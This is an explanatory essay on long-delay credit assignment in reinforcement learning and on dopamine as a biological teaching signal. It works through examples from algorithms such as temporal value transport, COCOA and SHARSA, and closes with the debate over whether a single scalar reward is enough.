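Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, gave an agent a memory that it could search. At every step the agent stores a compressed record of what is happening, and it learns to retrieve whichever old records help it to predict rewards. Their algorithm, temporal value transport, uses these retrievals to assign credit. Whenever the agent recalls an old moment strongly enough, the algorithm adds to the reward for that moment:

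reward at t ← reward at t + η · w(t) · V

V is the agent's estimate of value just after the recall, w(t) is the share of its attention on the record from time t, and η is a number that limits how much value passes back.

Suppose the eater begins to feel queasy at a quarter to six and expects the worst, so V is −1. If 90% of the eater's attention goes to the memory of the dish and η is 0.9, the algorithm adds a reward of −0.81 at noon. The 345-minute delay doesn't affect the calculation. The algorithm leaves recent memories to ordinary TD learning. With a discount factor of 0.96, "recent" means the last 25 steps, so the algorithm would add no reward for the toast at half past five.

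In the key-to-door task, the agent begins in a room with a key, then spends time collecting apples worth five points each, and finally reaches a locked door with a reward behind it. Picking up the key brings no immediate reward, and the apples add so much random variation to the return that the key's effect is hard to detect. Only the agent with value transport learned to pick up the key reliably.

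At first, the agent occasionally picked up the key by chance. It then learned to recall at the door whether it had the key, because this predicted whether a reward was coming. Each recall passed value back to the moment when it had picked up the key, so it learned to pick up the key more often. At the start of the episode, the returns it learned from varied nearly a hundred times less than the full undiscounted return.

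In a version with only bad outcomes, the agent lost 1 point if it had one key, 10 if it had another, and 20 if it had none. It learned to limit the loss. It also solved a task with two delays, in which it needed a key to see a coloured square and had to remember the square to earn a reward later.

Value transport depends on the agent recalling the right things. Even when a task contains no long delay, an unnecessary recall can send value back and reward something irrelevant. In a set of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with the algorithm as without it on many, and slightly worse on one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that, unlike RUDDER, value transport isn't guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour. Hung and colleagues themselves call it a heuristic and say it learns slowly, whereas people can sometimes connect distant events quickly, though not always correctly.

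Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, used memory in a different way. Their agent learns to explain each reward as a sum of contributions from earlier states:

reward now ≈ b(present state) + g(present state) · [c(state 1) + c(state 2) + …]

The function c gives the contribution of each past state, b gives the effect of the present one, and g, between 0 and 1, determines whether the past matters at this moment. Once the agent has learned c, it adds c to its reward as soon as it enters a state, without waiting for the outcome. If c(eating the dish) is −1, the agent receives the penalty at noon each later time it eats the dish, much as it would from a disgusting taste in Dayan's account. But the agent learns this early signal from experience, while an animal is born with at least some of its likes and dislikes.

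Raposo and colleagues tested this with the game Catch, in which a paddle catches falling balls. They withheld all points until the end of each 20-ball episode. The agent with synthetic returns learned to catch all 20 balls within 60 million steps, while the same agent without them averaged 13 catches after 200 million. The contribution function rose whenever the agent caught a ball, although the game gave no reward at that moment.

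On the Atari game Skiing, where the penalty for missed gates comes at the end, their agent reached human performance in 25 times fewer steps than Agent57, which had the best published result before then. The comparison uses each agent's best run, so it gives little evidence of how reliably the method works.

One illness isn't enough to determine the contributions. A value of −1 for the dish, −1 for the quarrel, or −1/360 for every minute would explain it equally well. To choose between these explanations, the agent needs days with different combinations of events. The method also assumes that each past state affects the reward at only one later moment. A meal that nourishes the eater at three o'clock and causes sickness at six would violate this assumption.

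In these agents, a later event brings back an earlier one directly, without working through the interval, as it did in the mice whose flavour cells became active again when the sickness signal reached the amygdala. But value transport searches a record of every step, and it takes many episodes to learn what to look for. In the mouse, a general sickness signal seems to reactivate whichever cells the meal left more responsive, and this works the first time. Value transport then changes the reward for an earlier choice, while in the mouse the change seems to happen in the flavour cells. Hung and colleagues did not intend their algorithm as a model of the brain.

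### How much did the choice change the odds?

An agent can also look back from an outcome and ask how much each action altered its probability. In 2019, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, hindsight credit assignment, which Pignatelli and colleagues describe as a principled way to measure an action's credit. Meulemans and colleagues developed it into counterfactual contribution analysis, or COCOA, in 2023. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) gives COCOA's measure as

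w = P(outcome | state, action) / P(outcome | state) − 1

The learner multiplies w by the reward that came with the outcome. An action that makes no difference to the outcome gets w = 0, however close together in time the two were.

Suppose the eater chooses between the dish and the sandwich by tossing a coin. The dish causes illness 80% of the time, and illness follows the sandwich 5% of the time for other reasons, so the chance of illness before the choice is 42.5%. For the dish, w = 0.8/0.425 − 1 = 0.88, and with a reward of −1 its credit is −0.88. For the sandwich, w = 0.05/0.425 − 1 = −0.88, so its credit is +0.88. After eating the dish and falling ill just once, the eater can use both numbers, and so become more inclined to order the sandwich without having eaten it. At three o'clock, with the dish already eaten, the chance of illness is 80% whether or not the eater answers the telephone,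 so w for the call is 0.8/0.8 − 1 = 0 and the call gets no credit.

To use the formula, the eater needs to know these probabilities. By Bayes' rule, w also equals

P(action | state, outcome) / P(action | state) − 1

which a learner can estimate by looking back at the occasions when the outcome happened. The eater chose the dish on 94% of the days that ended in illness and on 50% of all days, and 0.94/0.5 − 1 is again 0.88.

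When the eater has been ill only once, this form assigns far more blame to unusual foods than to common ones. Suppose that on the sick day the eater had a dish they order on one day in ten, along with toast, which they eat on 19 days out of 20. The crude estimate is 1/0.1 − 1 = 9 for the dish and 1/0.95 − 1 ≈ 0.05 for the toast. Animals also blame unusual foods more, and the estimate reproduces this without a built-in preference for new foods. But a telephone quarrel that day would get as much blame as the dish if it were equally rare, so rarity alone doesn't explain why rats blame tastes and ignore lights and noises.

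Harutyunyan and colleagues' original version looks back from the state in which the reward arrived, which can contain traces of harmless actions. If at six the eater still remembers the quarrel, they must have answered the telephone, so the probability that they answered is 1. For an eater who answers half of all calls, this gives w = 1/0.5 − 1 = 1, and the method would assign the call full blame. COCOA looks back from the rewarding event instead, which here is the illness. Knowing that the eater fell ill doesn't change the probability that they answered, so w = 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes this change as reducing the older method's tendency to give false credit.

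The method in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* removes luck by subtracting, from the actual return, an expected return that takes later events into account. If the eater learns in the evening that half the office has the same virus, the expected return for the day falls and the dish gets less of the blame. The later information must not reveal which lunch the eater chose, or the subtraction would remove part of the effect the eater is trying to measure.

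All these methods depend on a learned model. If the model represents a coincidence as a cause, they will assign credit to the coincidence. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, which covers versions of these methods for language models, warns that knowing the outcome is not enough to tell whether an action contributed to it or the outcome was luck.

COCOA can also miss a real cause. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* finds that COCOA gives no credit to actions that had no effect, but doesn't always give credit to those that did. For example, if an eater orders the dish every day, the chance of illness given the dish is the same as the overall chance, so w is 0.

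COCOA's credits also don't necessarily add up to the total return, whereas Shapley values, which come from the theory of dividing a team's gains, do. Suppose the dish causes illness, with a reward of −1, only when eaten with wine. Leaving out either one would have prevented the illness, so a simple comparison assigns −1 to each and −2 in total. The Shapley value averages each one's effect over the orders in which the two could have been added, which gives each −0.5. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* applies this idea to reinforcement learning using an explicit causal model.

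The most recent method, from *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (October 2026), is simpler. It either marks a step as a "bookmark" or gives it no credit. In small problems, it decides with a test that uses only event counts, so it needs no learned model of what might have happened. The paper acknowledges that this makes the method less general than COCOA.

### Taking longer steps

The remaining approach leaves the reward where it is and reduces the number of steps it has to cross. One way is to use just one of the *n-step* targets that TD(λ) averages:

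target = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ)

If the eater's n is 60, the penalty moves back an hour per illness instead of a minute. It reaches lunch at the sixth illness, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate for lunch reaches half its correct value after just under 60 illnesses instead of 3,600. But the target is noisier. If every minute brings a random +0.1 or −0.1, the target's variance rises from 0.01 to 0.6, still well below the 3.6 of waiting until evening.

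For a long time it was unclear whether this mattered much in large systems, since more data or bigger networks might overcome a long delay. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with four simulated robot tasks: rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm, two button puzzles, and guiding a humanoid robot through a giant maze. The agents learned from recorded behaviour alone, and the reward indicated only whether they had reached the goal.

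The researchers trained four standard methods on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion recorded steps. Earlier work had typically used about a million. The researchers also made the tasks easier in other ways, such as by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images, so that their length would be the main difficulty.

None of the four methods solved all the tasks, even with a billion steps, and all of them failed completely with the eight cubes. Their scores often stopped improving well below the maximum. The same methods did well with two cubes or a smaller puzzle, so the recordings probably didn't cause the failures. Using a network 35 times as large helped on some tasks but wasn't enough to master them, and changing the learning rate, batch size and length of training did no better overall.

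Park and colleagues compared one-step and 64-step learning on an artificial combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. As the lock grew longer, the one-step learner's performance fell faster. Its TD errors were about as small as the 64-step learner's, but its estimates were much further from the true values, and this gap grew with distance from the goal. One-step learning compares only neighbouring estimates, so an error they share is hard to detect.

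Switching one of the standard methods to n-step targets, with nothing else changed, greatly improved its results on many of the robot tasks. But even if all the values are correct, the right first move towards a distant goal can still be hard to learn. Park and colleagues therefore divided the agent into two levels. The upper level picks a subgoal several steps ahead, and the lower level chooses actions to reach it. This helped on a different set of tasks, including the eight cubes, where agents without subgoals had made no progress.

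Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both. It generates several subgoals like those in the recordings, estimates the value of each with an n-step target, and picks the best. SHARSA and a variant that also estimates values at the lower level were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks.

This is good evidence that long chains of estimates cause problems that more data alone doesn't fix, at least when learning from recordings. It is weaker evidence about agents that learn by practice, because they can go back and test an estimate that looks wrong. No method reached a perfect score on all four tasks, and SHARSA sometimes did worse with more data. Park and colleagues say that using two levels reduces the build-up of errors but doesn't eliminate it, and that n-step methods assume the recorded behaviour is nearly ideal within each short stretch. If the eater ordered the dish at noon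 and made a mistake at half past twelve, a method with an hour-long step would attribute the results of both actions to the order.

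## Does the brain teach itself with one signal or several?

The algorithms described so far all learn from one number per step. Since the 1990s, the leading theory of reward learning in neuroscience has been that the brain uses a similar number. Midbrain cells release dopamine, a chemical messenger, across large parts of the brain, and according to this theory their firing broadcasts a single TD error.

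### The burst that moves from the juice to the light

The best-known support comes from a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes how monkeys saw a flash of light and then received a bit of apple or juice. At first, their dopamine neurons did not respond to the light but fired a burst when the reward came. After training, the neurons fired at the light instead, and their activity dipped if the reward did not come.

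The TD error changes in the same way. Let γ be 1 and the juice be worth 1. Before training, all values are zero, so the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the light has a value of 1. The monkey can't predict when the light will flash, so the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The error at the juice is now 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if no juice comes it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

The TD error includes the change in value from one moment to the next, so dopamine should rise when an animal's prospects suddenly improve, even if the animal receives no reward. A later experiment, described in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, tested this by putting mice in a virtual environment and teleporting them closer to a reward or farther from it. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose briefly after a jump forward and fell briefly after a jump back.

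These results are good evidence that many dopamine neurons carry something like a TD error, but not that they all carry the same one. The monkeys had only snacks to predict, so the recordings would probably have looked much the same even if their brains had separate errors for food and danger.

### Different neurons, different errors

The theory worked less well when animals did more complicated tasks. In 2019 Ben Engelhard, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published recordings of dopamine neurons in mice that were finding their way through a virtual maze. Some neurons responded to things the mice saw, and others to movement or to the mental demands of the task. A simple TD model could not explain the data, although Daw had expected it to.

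He and his colleagues have since proposed that each neuron receives information about only some features of the world and calculates only its share of the error. The population would together provide the complete TD error, so the brain would still have a single error, divided among many neurons.

Dopamine neurons that connect to the tail of the striatum are harder to explain this way. The Transmitter reports that some respond to threats but not to rewards, and seem to teach mice to avoid danger. Others respond to *action prediction errors*, the difference between the movement an animal makes and the one it usually makes in that situation. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Greenstreet and colleagues called this a value-free teaching signal, because it doesn't depend on how well the movement turned out.

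Suppose the eater turns left at a corner on nine walks home out of ten. Turning left again gives an action prediction error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which slightly strengthens the habit whether or not the eater falls ill that evening. If the route home depends on a signal like this, getting ill from lunch need not change the route.

Dopamine neurons also seem to differ in how steeply they discount the future, as Masset and colleagues reported in *Nature* the same year. These differences could help an animal work out when a reward will come. A neuron with a discount factor of 0.9 would give the same value, 0.35, to a reward of 1 that is ten steps away and an immediate reward of 0.35. A second neuron with a discount factor of 0.99 would distinguish them, valuing the distant reward at 0.90 and the immediate one at 0.35. But the delays in that work lasted seconds, so it does little to explain how an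 animal links a meal to an illness six hours later.

### What a songbird has to learn

*Dopamine for performance evaluation* describes how a young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song, often his father's, and spends the next couple of months learning to copy it by something like trial and error. Singing a note correctly brings him no food or water. If dopamine teaches him to sing, it has to reflect how well his song matches the one he memorised.

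In 2016 Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues tested this by distorting what finches heard as they sang, so that some syllables sounded wrong. Dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when an expected distortion did not happen. The Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) describes a version in which the researchers distorted one syllable half the time and another a fifth of the time. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should expect 0.5 from the first syllable and 0.8 from the second. A clean version then gives an error of 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second, and the neurons responded more to the first.

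Young birds' natural mistakes have a similar effect. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) describes a program that scored thousands of practice attempts while researchers measured dopamine in the basal ganglia, which help animals learn skills. The University of Washington's *Fairhall Lab and Columbia University researchers join forces on groundbreaking study tracking dopamine in birdsong learning* describes related work in which dopamine rose after attempts that were closer to the bird's eventual adult song and fell after worse ones. Dopamine also predicted how the song would change. In *Actor-critic reinforcement learning in the songbird*, Chen and Goldberg (2020) argue that learning a song and learning to get juice use the same basic mechanism.

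The bird must also decide when to practise and when to look for food. Byrnes points out in *Reward Is Not Enough* that the reward should be higher when the bird sings well, so that its song improves, but that practising should be more rewarding the worse it sings, because a bird that sings badly needs more practice. Rewarding improvement instead wouldn't resolve this conflict, because a bird that improved slowly would have little reason to carry on.

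Suppose the quality of a bird's song is q, on a scale from 0 to 10. The reward for singing might be q, and the reward for choosing to practise might be 10 − q. If the brain added the two rewards, the total would always be 10, and the bird could learn nothing from it. Byrnes proposes sending the rewards to different parts of the brain, and cites a 2011 paper by Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg as evidence that birds do this.

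The dopamine recordings support only half of this account, because they show a signal that rises with the quality of the song but not one that makes practice more attractive to a poor singer. Goldberg and his colleagues found that when a female answered a male's song, his dopamine neurons stopped responding to water and to his own singing, and responded to her call instead. Such switching requires fewer neurons, but it would not solve Byrnes's problem, because the bird needs both rewards during the same practice session.

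### Separate compartments in the fly

The clearest anatomical evidence for several signals comes from fruit flies. A fly learns what smells predict using its *mushroom body*, a part of the brain divided into compartments. Adam Marblestone, who used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, writes in the magazine Asterisk that flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which different dopamine neurons responded to sugar, water, courtship and harmful events.

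With separate signals, the learning rule Δθᵢ = α · δ · zᵢ becomes

Δθᵢ = α · δₖ · zᵢ

where δₖ is the error for the compartment k that contains connection i. If sugar follows a smell, the connections in a sugar compartment can change while those in a compartment for harm stay the same.

Separate errors would also help explain why Garcia and Koelling's rats blamed a taste for sickness but blamed lights and noise for a shock. A learner that multiplies a single error by eligibility traces can't do this, because the traces are already in place when the punishment comes. If sickness and shock both produce an error of −1, they change the learner in the same way. With two errors, the brain can keep traces of tastes for one and traces of sights and sounds for the other. The traces for sickness could also last for hours without all the others having to last as long. The sickness pathway from the gut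 to the amygdala could provide such an error, but it would not distinguish the dish from the coffee and the toast, which also have tastes.

### Chocolate that comes early

Mammals keep separate predictions too. In *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model*, Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023) trained eight rats to choose between two wells. One well gave a drop of chocolate or vanilla milk after half a second, and the second well gave the other flavour after three seconds. Both wells then gave a drop of water five seconds after the rat's arrival. The researchers occasionally swapped the delays, and sometimes swapped the flavours at the same time. The rats liked both flavours equally.

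When a rat expected chocolate milk after three seconds but got a drop of milk after half a second, its dopamine neurons fired at the surprise, whether the drop was chocolate or vanilla. At three seconds, their firing dipped if the drop had been vanilla, as though the chocolate was now missing, but didn't change if it had been chocolate, as though the rat knew that the chocolate had come early. Their response to the water changed little.

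A learner with a single running prediction can't treat the two cases differently, because both flavours have the same reward value. Takahashi and colleagues tried four versions of such a learner, and none reproduced the effect of flavour. A model with separate predictions for chocolate, vanilla and water did reproduce it.

The dip was clear only on the first trial after a swap, so the predictions are probably not completely separate. All these responses also came from the same group of neurons, so the experiment is better evidence that several predictions feed into the error than that the brain broadcasts several errors.

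### One value for each need

Millidge and colleagues propose a simple way for an animal to use separate predictions. They treat the reward at each moment as a weighted sum of components, called *reward bases*:

r = Σ mᵢrᵢ

Here rᵢ is the amount of one kind of reward, such as food or water, and mᵢ is how much the animal currently needs it. The animal learns a separate value for each kind by ordinary TD learning:

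δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

It combines these values only when it needs to compare its options, using its needs at that moment:

V(s) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(s)

Suppose a kitchen has a food value of 5 and a water value of 1, while a stream has values of 0 and 4. For a hungry animal with weights of 1 for food and 0.5 for water, the kitchen is worth 5.5 and the stream 2. If the animal becomes thirsty and its weights change to 0.1 and 1, the kitchen is worth 1.5 and the stream 4, so the animal can go straight to the stream. An ordinary TD learner that had stored only the totals, 5.5 and 2, would keep going to the kitchen until new experience corrected them.

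The model also explains why Robinson and Berridge's salt-deprived rats immediately ran to the lever that came before the salty water. Suppose the lever's salt value is 1 and the weight for salt is normally −1, so the lever is worth −1. If the injections change the weight to 2, the lever becomes worth 2. An ordinary TD learner would have stored only the −1 and would avoid the lever until it had tasted the salt again.

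The rats' behaviour has other explanations. One commenter on *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Millidge's essay explaining the model, suggests that the rats imagined the salt and how it would feel. Millidge thinks a simpler process is more likely, because insects adjust to their needs without a cortex. Byrnes holds that innate circuits judge a learned prediction of salt. In comments on his essay *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), he adds that gnawing the lever did not bring the salt, so the rats may simply have acted vigorously on whatever had their attention. But all three explanations require the rats to have learned that the lever predicted salt, and a learner that stored only "bad" would have lost that information.

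The preprint *Reward-Bases*, by Millidge, Song and colleagues, describes similar evidence from dopamine. After rats ate their fill of either food or sucrose, the lever for that reward produced less dopamine on the next trial than the lever for the other, before the rats had tasted either again.

By contrast, rats that had learned an aversion to a food kept pressing the lever for it until they had tasted the food again. The model explains part of this difference. Fullness changes the weights immediately, while an illness changes how good one food is, and a TD learner has to discover that change from experience. But it doesn't explain why tasting the food away from the lever was enough.

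Recordings from individual neurons provide weaker support. Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published experiment that recorded dopamine neurons while an animal expected different kinds of reward, and it included 19 neurons from one monkey. All 19 responded to how much the monkey valued the reward, but seven also responded to whether it was juice or banana. One neuron fired less than usual when the monkey expected its second-favourite reward, a large piece of banana. Most of the neurons seemed to carry a mixture of the two errors. Millidge and colleagues showed in a simulation that a network could still learn the correct values from such mixtures.

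In the simplest version of the model, the animal learns equally well about everything, regardless of what it needs. Real animals seem to learn less about food when they are full, so Millidge and colleagues also multiply each error by the current need. This change makes the salt experiment harder to explain, because the rats learned about the salt lever without ever having needed salt. The combined value is also correct only for the behaviour the animal followed while learning. An animal that has always walked from the stream to the kitchen has learned the water value of that habit, which may be much lower than the water value of staying at the stream.

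Sickness could be another component. Suppose the dish has a food value of 1 and a sickness value of 1, and the weights are 1 for food and −3 for sickness. The dish is then worth 1 − 3 = −2, so the eater refuses it while still knowing that it is filling. The illness changes only the sickness values, not the food values. The delay is still a problem, because one-step TD learning would carry the sickness error back to noon as slowly as before.

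### Looking back from the outcome

Some researchers doubt that dopamine carries a TD error at all. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"). In this model, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back at what came before it. The animal then turns what it finds into a prediction, rather than updating a prediction at every moment.

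Namboodiri, in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, describes someone who feels sick after eating at a new restaurant and looks back for the cause. In a simplified version of this account, the animal compares how often a cue came before the outcome with how often the cue was present anyway. Suppose the person ate a dish in the eight hours before every illness, but in the eight hours before only 1% of all other moments. The difference is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If they also ate toast before every illness, but before half of all other moments, the difference for toast is only 0.5. This method resembles the hindsight methods described in the last section. An animal using it would blame a new restaurant as readily as a new flavour, though, so the method would need an added preference for tastes to match what rats do.

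Jeong and colleagues compared ANCCR with a standard TD model in 11 experiments, and ANCCR predicted dopamine release better in all of them. For example, when mice repeatedly received sugar at unpredictable times, the TD model predicted that their dopamine response would shrink, but the response grew. Namboodiri also argues that TD learning requires an animal to track the time since every cue that might matter, which he thinks is impossible.

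The head of the group that teleported the mice replies, in an essay in The Transmitter defending TD learning, that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple versions of the theory. TD learning is also retrospective, since each error changes the values of earlier states. The essay's author adds that ANCCR doesn't reproduce the rise and fall of dopamine in the teleporting experiment. ANCCR also needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine falls further when a reward that was 90% likely doesn't arrive than when one that was 10% likely doesn't.

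Joe Paton, a neuroscientist at the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme, told The Transmitter that he and his colleagues had repeated Jeong's tests and could explain most of the data with TD models, although they had not yet published the work. Namboodiri accepted that this was a fair point, but objected that researchers use different versions of TD learning for different experiments and no single version explains them all. Being able to adjust the theory to fit each result makes it hard to prove wrong.

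Burke, Namboodiri and colleagues have since reported that mice learned about as much from a tenth as many pairings of a cue and a reward, spread over the same total time. A basic TD learner gains more from ten pairings than from one, so to match this result it would need a learning rate that rises when rewards are rare. If learning from illness works the same way, the rarity of illness could help to explain why animals learn so much from one episode. But even the mice with widely spaced rewards needed several pairings.

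This dispute is mostly about what dopamine means, and either side could be right whether the brain has one teaching signal or many.

### Innate reactions as teaching signals

As Marblestone describes in Asterisk, Byrnes has proposed a broader theory in which the brain has a great many teaching signals. The theory divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and striatum and contains almost no knowledge at birth, and a *steering subsystem*, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem and is mostly innate. The steering subsystem produces reactions such as flinching, laughing and crying, which train the learning subsystem.

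In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone uses spiders to explain how this might work. When a small dark thing skitters towards someone, an innate circuit makes them flinch. Another group of neurons learns to predict the flinch from whatever was active in the brain just before it. That activity included the person's idea of a spider, so these neurons come to respond to the idea. Later, the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to activate them, without the innate circuit having to process language.

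Byrnes calls such predictors *Thought Assessors* and suggests that there are hundreds or thousands of them. One predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, and the others predict particular reactions. Each learns from its own correct answer, so if someone expects to flinch and doesn't, the error can correct the flinch predictor without changing the others. A nausea predictor that received information about tastes but not about lights would learn as Garcia and Koelling's rats did.

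The theory also offers an answer to Ned's trouble with the spider. *Reward Is Not Enough* proposes that basic sensory areas learn only to predict what comes next, so a fright can't train them to stop seeing spiders. In this theory, the circuits that calculate reward hardly learn at all, because if reward could train them, they might simply come to produce higher rewards.

Parts of this view are well supported. Flies have many kinds of dopamine neuron, songbirds have an error signal for singing, and the hypothalamus helps to control social behaviour in mice. Marblestone also cites a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea of a complicated innate teaching system, but these regions also regulate hormones, sleep and body temperature, which might require many cell types anyway.

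The Thought Assessors are still a conjecture, and so is their number. Byrnes suggests that most are in and around the striatum, but that is also conjecture. Marblestone told Patel that the theory is "very speculative". He thinks testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects, and probably more than a few years.

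## Do several reward signals help an artificial learner?

Programmers can choose how many reward signals an artificial learner gets, and most choose one. In 2021, four leading reinforcement learning researchers argued that one is enough to produce intelligence, which started a dispute about what a learner can achieve with a single reward signal.

### The case for one reward and the reply

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that every ability we associate with intelligence serves the maximisation of reward. They mainly argue that even a simple goal requires many abilities if the world is complicated enough. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger must recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them, and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. An agent that got +1 for every round pebble it collected might eventually have to understand the tides, persuade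 people to help, and set up a company.

Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its reward was 0 until the end of each game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems, and had struggled to combine the results. AlphaZero learned them all together from wins and losses, and discovered new openings.

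A board game has one clear goal, however. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that animals have many. Evolution may favour a single result, reproduction, but the squirrel has separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, so Vamplew and colleagues conclude that one signal could not combine these drives. The difference in urgency doesn't prove their conclusion, because a single reward could subtract 10 for each minute of pain and 0.01 for each minute of hunger.

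Their stronger objection is to weighted sums. Silver and colleagues say that a scalar can represent several objectives as a weighted sum. Suppose three lunches get scores out of ten for pleasure and for health. Fried fish gets 10 and 0, a plain salad gets 0 and 10, and soup gets 4 and 4. Someone who wants a lunch that is tolerable in both respects should choose soup, but soup never gets the highest weighted sum. If pleasure has weight w and health has weight 1 − w, fish scores 10w, salad scores 10(1 − w), and soup always scores 4. The scores for fish and salad add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more.

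A single reward equal to the lower of the two scores works for one meal but not for a whole day. It gives soup 4, and fish and salad 0 each. Fish for lunch and salad for dinner bring totals of 10 and 10 on the two scores, which is better than the 8 and 8 from two bowls of soup. But the rewards add up to 0 for the fish and salad, and to 8 for the soup.

To fix this, the reward can be the change in the lower of the two running totals. The lower total is 0 after the fish and 10 after the salad. This single reward expresses the goal, provided the state includes both totals. But the learner gets no reward for choosing the fish until dinner, so it has to learn across a delay that separate rewards for pleasure and health would not have created.

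### Which goals fit in one number?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a single reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among gambles on histories. They proved that a suitable reward exists if the preferences meet five conditions, and only then:

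- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two options, even if it finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers soup to salad and salad to toast, it prefers soup to toast.
- *Independence*: if it prefers soup to fish, it also prefers a coin toss between soup and bread to a coin toss between fish and bread.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers soup to bread and bread to poison, some gamble between soup and poison is exactly as good as bread.
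- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step t at the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the first four in their theory of rational choice. With the fifth, the value u of a history satisfies

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is step t followed by history h, and r(t) is the reward for the step. This is the ordinary return, except that the discount factor can change from one step to the next.

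An eater who won't accept any extra risk of poisoning, however pleasant the meal, breaks continuity, because it never values a gamble that includes poison as highly as bread. Vamplew and colleagues cite such goals, called *lexicographic*, as ones a scalar cannot represent. In practice, a large penalty can come very close. If pleasure never exceeds 10 and the eater ignores differences in risk below one in a million, a penalty of more than ten million for poisoning makes it always put safety first.

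A limit on risk violates the independence axiom. Suppose the eater wants as much pleasure as possible, but with at most a 1% chance of illness. Oysters taste better than soup but carry a 2% risk, so the eater prefers soup, which carries none. Then suppose a coin toss decides whether the eater gets the chosen dish or plain bread. The risk from choosing oysters falls to 1%, within the limit, so the eater now prefers oysters.

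*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that some simple goals can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. A similar goal is to eat fish one day and meat the next, in either order. If Monday's lunch was fish, meat must earn more than fish on Tuesday, and if it was meat, fish must earn more. Such a reward can meet both conditions only if the state on Tuesday includes Monday's lunch.

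Bowling and colleagues show that preferences like these violate the temporal condition. A better memory can fix this, both for these preferences and for some goals that penalise variation in the return. Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable behaviours in tiny worlds, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express. Such goals are therefore not limited to a few contrived cases, although people's goals are probably less arbitrary than random ones.

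### A goal can fit and still be slow to learn

The eater's wish to avoid illness meets all five conditions. A reward of −1 at six o'clock expresses it perfectly, but a one-step TD learner still needs about 3,600 illnesses to move its estimate for lunch halfway to the correct value. Abel and colleagues state that their analysis ignores how reward affects learning. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience a reward-maximising agent would need.

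In one of Abel and colleagues' experiments, learning speed varied a lot even with a single reward signal. An agent had to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding a fire, and its moves sometimes slipped sideways. One version of the agent got +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire. Another got a reward that the researchers had computed from a description of the behaviour they wanted, and it learned that behaviour much faster. The comparison slightly favours the computed reward, because the +1/−1 reward encouraged somewhat different behaviour. But both agents got one number per step, so the number of signals can't explain the difference in speed.

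Silver and colleagues also ask whether a single reward might be too poor a signal to learn from. They answer that the agent can learn from other signals too, such as its predictions of what it will see next and its own estimates of value. They therefore defend a single reward as the agent's goal, but let the agent use many internal signals to learn.

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes ends up unsure how much he disagrees with *Reward Is Enough*. He finds its claim trivial if it means that evolution produced intelligence by maximising one thing, but thinks it is false if it means that one reward trains the whole brain during an animal's life. If an agent with many separately trained parts still counts as maximising reward, there is little left to disagree about.

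### One value for each reward

An agent with a *vector* of rewards gets a list of numbers at each step instead of a single number. Reward bases, described in the last section, combine the separate values in a weighted sum, but other rules are possible. For example, the eater could reject every dish whose expected sickness is above some limit, then choose the most pleasant of the rest.

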